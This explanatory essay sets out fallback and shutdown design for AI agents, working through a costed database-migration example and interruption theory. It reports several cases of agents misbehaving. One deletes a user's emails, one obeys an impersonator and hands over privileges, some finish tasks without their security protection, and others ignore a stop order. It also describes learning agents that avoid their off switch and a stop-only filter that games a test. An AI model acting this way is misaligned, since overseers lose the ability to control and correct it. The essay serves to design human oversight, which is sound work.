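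A separate layer can also keep working when the model fails. An instruction to the model can get lost, as Summer Yue's did. For this reason, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, not just through instructions.

One objection is that Tallam's speed figure, in microseconds, covers only the decision to roll back, while the rollback itself may take hours or fail. Tallam has not yet tested the whole system with a live agent. The layer also has to detect failures even when every action is permitted. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that monitoring single actions is no longer enough for models that work alone for hours or weeks. Tallam's layer is meant to address this by checking the plan and recording the session, but somebody still has to write rules that identify a bad sequence of actions.

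Permissions can get in the way too. In Tallam's design, an agent's authority is the overlap between the permissions of everyone in the chain that gave it the job:

*A* = *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ,

where *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the permissions of each person or agent in the chain. Suppose a manager may make and cancel payments but lets a planning agent only make them. Any agent that the planning agent calls can then pay an invoice but not cancel the payment. This limits what a faulty agent can do, but it also means that the agent cannot undo its own mistake. Software that holds the fallback duty therefore needs some permissions that the agent lacks, and those permissions need protection from the agent.

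The failed shutdown in September shows that the software can also break. This is a reason to test it regularly and to have a person ready to step in, but not to rely on that person first to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

### The case for people

People can weigh things that nobody wrote into the rules. An employee might know that a supplier will hold an order if someone calls, or that the shop can stay closed another hour because it is a public holiday. People can also answer for the decision, pay compensation and change the procedure afterwards. A program can do none of this unless a person or company takes responsibility for it.

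The practical objection is that each person can review only a limited number of requests. Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each ask for approval three times an hour, and a careful answer takes two minutes. Answering them all takes 20 hours of work every hour, so the company needs at least 20 people who do nothing else. With fewer, the queue grows, as it did for Waymo's remote staff, or people start to approve requests without reading them. IMDA suggests tracking how quickly approvers respond and how often they overrule the agent, which would at least reveal anyone who approves every request within two seconds.

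People may also judge an AI system's decisions badly, partly because they cannot always see how it reached them, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Someone who joins halfway through a failure has even less information, as the second Global Hawk crew found.

People can still be responsible despite these objections, which only count against making them respond within seconds. The deploying organisation should hold the fallback duty, because it chose to use the agent, can usually access the affected systems and can pay for the damage. It can meet the duty by having the running software perform the immediate fallback, much as a Level 4 car does, and by naming a person to deal with whatever the software can't. The software should not have to wait for that person if the harm is growing. The agent may suggest a repair, but something outside the agent should be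 able to reject it.

The user should hold the duty only if they have agreed to it and have enough warning time and access to carry it out. The owners of outside systems are responsible for safeguards within those systems, such as recognising a repeated payment, because no deployer can add them.

This arrangement works less well for someone who runs an agent at home. Yue was both the user and the deployer of the agent that deleted her emails. Few private users have a colleague on call or know how to write recovery rules. For them, the company that supplies the agent should have to build in a working fallback, just as UN Regulation 157 makes the carmaker, not the driver, responsible for ensuring that the car can stop itself.

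## What would a minimal risk condition for an AI agent have to say?

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when work may resume. The EU's AI Act is one of the seven, and it uses the term "safe state" without defining it.

Industrial law has dealt with a similar problem. Cutting the power to a chemical plant can release heat and pressure that the running process was containing, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. Perez notes that even when a US federal court halts work that poses an imminent danger, the law requires that the work be allowed to stop "in a safe and orderly manner".

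### A proposed definition

The following definition is a synthesis of the vehicle rules and the research on agents, and no standards body has adopted it:

A minimal risk condition for an AI agent is the end state, among those its system can still reach, with the lowest expected harm until a competent person takes charge. The system may reach it by halting, undoing the work, finishing it, or holding it and handing it over.

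Halting leaves everything as it is, while holding means the agent may take a few more actions, such as reopening a closed shop, to put the work in a state that can wait until a person takes over. A competent person understands the problem and has the access and authority to deal with it. Harm includes any lasting damage from the fallback itself and losses that build up before a person takes over.

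An agent has fewer options as a job proceeds. Once it has cancelled the old host in the database move, for example, it can no longer undo the move. Before the agent's first consequential action, halting is nearly always best, as the quitting experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues suggests.

Unlike the definition in J3016, this definition requires a comparison, so the word "minimal" is accurate. But it still sets no upper limit on harm, so the resulting state need not be safe, as with cars.

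### What it must specify

Whoever takes over needs to know more than which end state the system chose. The table lists five things to specify, with example entries for a database move that halted after the address switch.

| Item | Question | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Outside effects | What has changed beyond the agent's own program, and what is still to come? | Visitors reach the new site; the old database still exists; no emails have gone out |
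| Access rights | Which passwords, keys and permissions still work? | The agent can still cancel the old host |
| Record | What did the agent do or attempt, and what is unknown? | Copying ended at 1.40 am; nobody has checked the copy |
| Notice | Who must hear about it, and how soon? | The engineer on call, by telephone, within five minutes |
| Resumption | Who may restart the work, and after what checks? | The same engineer, after comparing the two databases |

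A minimal risk condition would have to address an agent's outside effects first, because no way of stopping the agent removes them. Perez identifies six places to stop an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Stopping at any of them leaves some problem. If the model stops, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If a tool becomes unavailable, the program may try another. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that staff need to find out what happened.

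*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats reversing an agent's actions as part of being able to interrupt it. It makes whoever controls the environment the agent runs in responsible for reversing its effects when necessary. The deployer, the platform provider or both may control that environment. If both do, they need to agree in advance who acts first, or each may wait for the other.

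Some effects begin only after the agent stops. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. The shutdown system has to disable that task before it stops the agent. It also has to cancel scheduled work and work that the agent has passed to other agents, and revoke their access. An independent verifier then checks what is still running. If a service must continue, a trusted replacement takes over first. Lu proposes this procedure for AI systems under test, but a deployed agent can also leave behind tasks that run after it stops.

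*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly calls for shutdown plans that identify which functions must continue by independent means. In the database move, the function that must continue is taking orders.

The record has to distinguish "not done" from "unknown". Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, logs whether each outgoing effect is pending, released or cancelled. If it crashes while running commands and finds only partial evidence of their progress, it refers the job to a person. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

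#### Does a stop order also stop the fallback?

A test scenario in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) checks whether an agent pauses when ordered to. To pass, the agent must stop making changes, hold or cancel queued operations, record where it stopped, report that it has paused and wait for explicit clearance. It fails if it acknowledges the order but keeps working.

This suits an interruption by someone who is ready to take over. But an agent that had closed a shop before the order and reopened it afterwards would also fail, because reopening is a further change. A definition therefore has to state whether a stop order also cancels the fallback. A reasonable rule is that the agent stops at once, and separate recovery software carries out the fallback unless the person who gave the order forbids it.

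Restarting the work needs its own rule. Lu would have people decide whether to restart, using the verifier's findings, after checking the configuration and any saved information the agent will reuse. Perez describes a comparable return to service for two of Anthropic's models, which the company withdrew in June 2026 after a US government order. Anthropic fixed the defect, the government validated the fix, and access returned in stages.

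### Choosing an end state for the database move

In the earlier example, stopping at the address switch was fairly harmless because the new site worked. Suppose this time the new site rejects some card payments, and the agent then fails. All the figures below are invented.

- **Halting** leaves the faulty site open, which costs the shop £400 an hour.
- **Undoing** means sending visitors back to the old site, reopening it and copying over any new orders. This costs £300 and works 95% of the time.
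- **Finishing** means correcting the payment settings, cancelling the old host and emailing customers. This costs £100 and works 80% of the time.

If undoing or finishing fails, some orders are lost or duplicated, and the total cost is £20,000. The average costs are then:

Undoing: 0.95 × £300 + 0.05 × £20,000 = £1,285

Finishing: 0.80 × £100 + 0.20 × £20,000 = £4,080

Halting: £400 × *t*, where *t* is the number of hours until help comes

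Finishing is the cheapest option when it works but the most expensive on average. It would have to succeed about 94% of the time to match the average cost of undoing. Halting is the best of the three only if help comes within about 3.2 hours (£1,285 divided by £400 an hour).

The best end state for the same fault can therefore depend on the time of day. At 2 pm, with an engineer half an hour away, halting costs £200 and is clearly best. At 2 am, with nobody available until 9 am, halting costs £2,800, so the system should undo the move.

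This comparison slightly understates the cost of halting, because the engineer still has to repair the site on arrival. If the repair costs another £400 on average, halting is best only if help comes within about 2.2 hours.

A good holding state could be better than all three. Suppose the recovery software can switch off card payments and invite customers to pay by bank transfer, which costs £100 to set up and reduces the loss to £50 an hour. Over the seven-hour night, the total is £450, or £850 with the engineer's repair. This is less than the cost of undoing the move, and it avoids the 5% chance of a £20,000 loss. But the shop has this option only if somebody built and tested it before the move began.

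### No credit for an agent that can only halt

An agent with no undo and no holding state could do nothing better at 2 am than halt. For cars, Smith distinguishes the attainable condition, which allows for the system's own limitations, from the expected condition, which does not. Halting would meet only the attainable condition, so it should not count as a success.

If the old hosting company is offline, no agent could send visitors back to the old site, so halting is both the attainable and the expected condition, leaving aside the holding state. If the old host is working but the developer never built an undo, the attainable condition is still to halt, but the expected condition is to undo. The agent then falls short by £1,515 (£2,800 minus £1,285). At 2 pm, with help close by, both agents should halt, so the missing undo does no harm then.

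Tests that do not make this distinction reward the wrong design. In the driving simulation by Pandya and colleagues, a filter that could only stop the agent had the lowest failure rate. They explain that it could "cheat", because stopping ended the simulation before the car hit anything. With this filter, the car safely reached its goal no more often than with no filter. A fair test would keep counting harm after the agent stops.

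Smith's difficulty in deciding where the automated driving system ends also applies to agents. In the PocketOS case, the agent's developer could blame the hosting company for offering a deletion call that could not be undone, and the hosting company could reply that nobody had to connect an agent to that call. A workable rule is to hold whoever chose a tool responsible for its limitations if a safer one was available.

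### Interruption as a change of policy

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), an early mathematical treatment of interruption, allowed for more than halting the agent. It studies how to keep reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect rewards, from learning to avoid their off switch.

In one example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner values the outdoor work more.

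Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, the rule by which the agent chooses actions. If *π* is the agent's normal policy and *π*ᵢₙₜ is the interruption policy, the probability that the agent takes action *a* is

*θI* × *π*ᵢₙₜ(*a*) + (1 − *θI*) × *π*(*a*),

where *I*, from 0 to 1, reflects whether the situation calls for an interruption, and *θ* sets how reliably the interruption takes effect. With *I* = 1 and *θ* = 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times out of ten. That policy might make a robot stop moving or step back from a cliff. For the database move, it could be to undo the switch.

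Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, interruptions do not distort what it learns, so that it comes to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning method, has this property because it estimates the value of the best next action, even when an interruption forces a different one. Sarsa, a similar method, lacks the property because it learns from the actions the agent takes, including forced ones, but a small change corrects this. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an idealised agent, which no real computer could run, has a weaker version of the property.

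These theorems hold for any interruption policy, including one that leaves the shop closed, so they do not show that the agent ends up in a good state. They describe behaviour only in the limit of endless learning, and *θ* may have to start below 1 and rise gradually, so an early press of the button might not work. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which excludes permanent losses such as a deleted database. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which include the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models.

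"Safely Interruptible Agents" comes closest to the problem of half-finished work in its conclusion, which considers an agent that knows it will be interrupted every night at 2 am. The agent should prepare its current tasks so that the interruption does little harm to them, which "may require a completely different solution".

### Objections and replies

#### A faulty agent may misjudge its own risk

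The fault that triggers the fallback may also distort the agent's estimate of whether the fallback will work. If the agent puts the chance of successfully undoing the move at 95% when it is really 80%, the true average cost of undoing is £4,240. Halting would be better for any wait of up to 10.6 hours, but the agent would choose to undo for any wait longer than 3.2 hours.

The recovery system that Pandya and colleagues trained showed such overconfidence in a simulation, where it identified only 56% of the actions from which it would fail to recover.

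The choice does not have to depend on the agent's judgement. The deployer can rehearse each fallback on a copy of the system, record how often it works, and have separate software choose a fallback based on those figures. The figures are also uncertain. If 95 out of 100 rehearsals succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%, which puts the longest acceptable wait for halting between 1.7 and 6.2 hours. If the fault has affected something the rehearsals depended on, the software should favour halting or holding, since a person can reverse that choice later.

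#### Recovery needs access that somebody could misuse

To undo the database move, the recovery software must be able to redirect the shop's web address and write to both databases. An attacker who took control of that software could do the same. Perez describes a precedent from 2017, when investigators found malware called Triton in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state.

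A false stop order can also do damage. In another case that Perez cites, a stranger changed their display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges.

An honest agent can also weaken security. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) found that when a security service fails partway through a task, agents often finish without its protection.

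Access for recovery should therefore be narrow and brief. Cordon's design limits each grant of authority to a particular purpose, resource and period, and each human approval to one action. A recovery system could likewise revoke the agent's rights, grant only the rights that the chosen fallback needs, and withdraw them afterwards. Perez adds that a system should verify, independently of the agent, who issued a stop order and whether that person is allowed to give it.

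This reduces the danger but does not remove it. For some jobs, the access needed to undo changes may be riskier than halting for a few hours, so the comparison of end states should include that risk.

#### Nobody can put a price on harm to other people

The £400 an hour covers only the shop's losses. If its customers lose another £600 an hour, halting costs £1,000 an hour and is best only if help comes within 1.3 hours. The shop may not know what its customers lose, and has little reason to find out. Some harms, such as a late delivery of medicine, have no agreed price.

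*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) offers a way to compare interventions in groups of agents without pricing everything. It sets a ceiling *ε* on the risk of a specified prohibited effect and a floor *u* on useful service. An authorised intervention *J* is acceptable if

Risk(*J*) ≤ *ε* and Service(*J*) ≥ *u*.

Risk here is the worst-case probability of the prohibited effect over a fixed period. In the paper's logistics example, risk is the chance that a dispatch still enters a closed region, and service is delivery to the other regions.

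In the database move, the prohibited effect could be losing or duplicating orders, with a ceiling of 1%. Undoing the move would exceed that at 5%, and finishing it would at 20%. A second requirement could be that at least nine in ten customers can order, which would rule out halting if the faulty site turns away more than a tenth of them. Only the holding state could then qualify. If the shop has no holding state, no option is acceptable, and it is better to discover this before the move starts.

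Somebody still has to choose the prohibited effects and the two limits, and the people at risk may have no say. But a regulator or customer can more easily challenge a published ceiling of 1% than a cost figure hidden inside a calculation. The two methods can also be used together, with the limits to exclude unacceptable end states and expected cost to choose among the rest.

#### A general-purpose agent has no fixed operating domain

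A carmaker can list the roads and weather for which it designed a car, but an AI agent may move a database one day and book flights the next. Its methods can also change during a job. Lu points out that if an agent's first approach fails, it may plan again, try another tool, pass work to other agents or write new code. Pandya and colleagues trained their recovery system for a fixed definition of failure. They used simulators, which many kinds of work don't have.

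No single end state suits every job, so a minimal risk condition has to apply to a particular task, with particular tools and permissions. Permissions can keep the agent within those limits even if it changes its plan. As Lu notes, a network rule can block internet access without anyone needing to know what the agent is trying to do.

Within those limits, the agent could follow a version of the rule that Brettin and colleagues proposed for remotely operated cars, taking a step only if an acceptable end state would still be reachable afterwards. In the database move, it could switch the web address, because visitors can be sent back, but it could not cancel the old host until separate software had checked the copy.

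This is less strict than blocking every action that cannot be undone, which worsened the strongest model's results in POLAR's tests. Once the copy has passed its check, the agent may cancel the old host, because finishing the move is then an acceptable end state. To use a new tool whose effects nobody has described, the agent would need a person's approval.

The rule depends on the quality of those descriptions, and the hardest part is describing what remains after an undo. Tallam calls clean rollback of actions with outside effects the hardest implementation problem in his design. Describing tools one at a time can also miss harm that arises only when an agent combines them, as in Cordon's example of the secret key.
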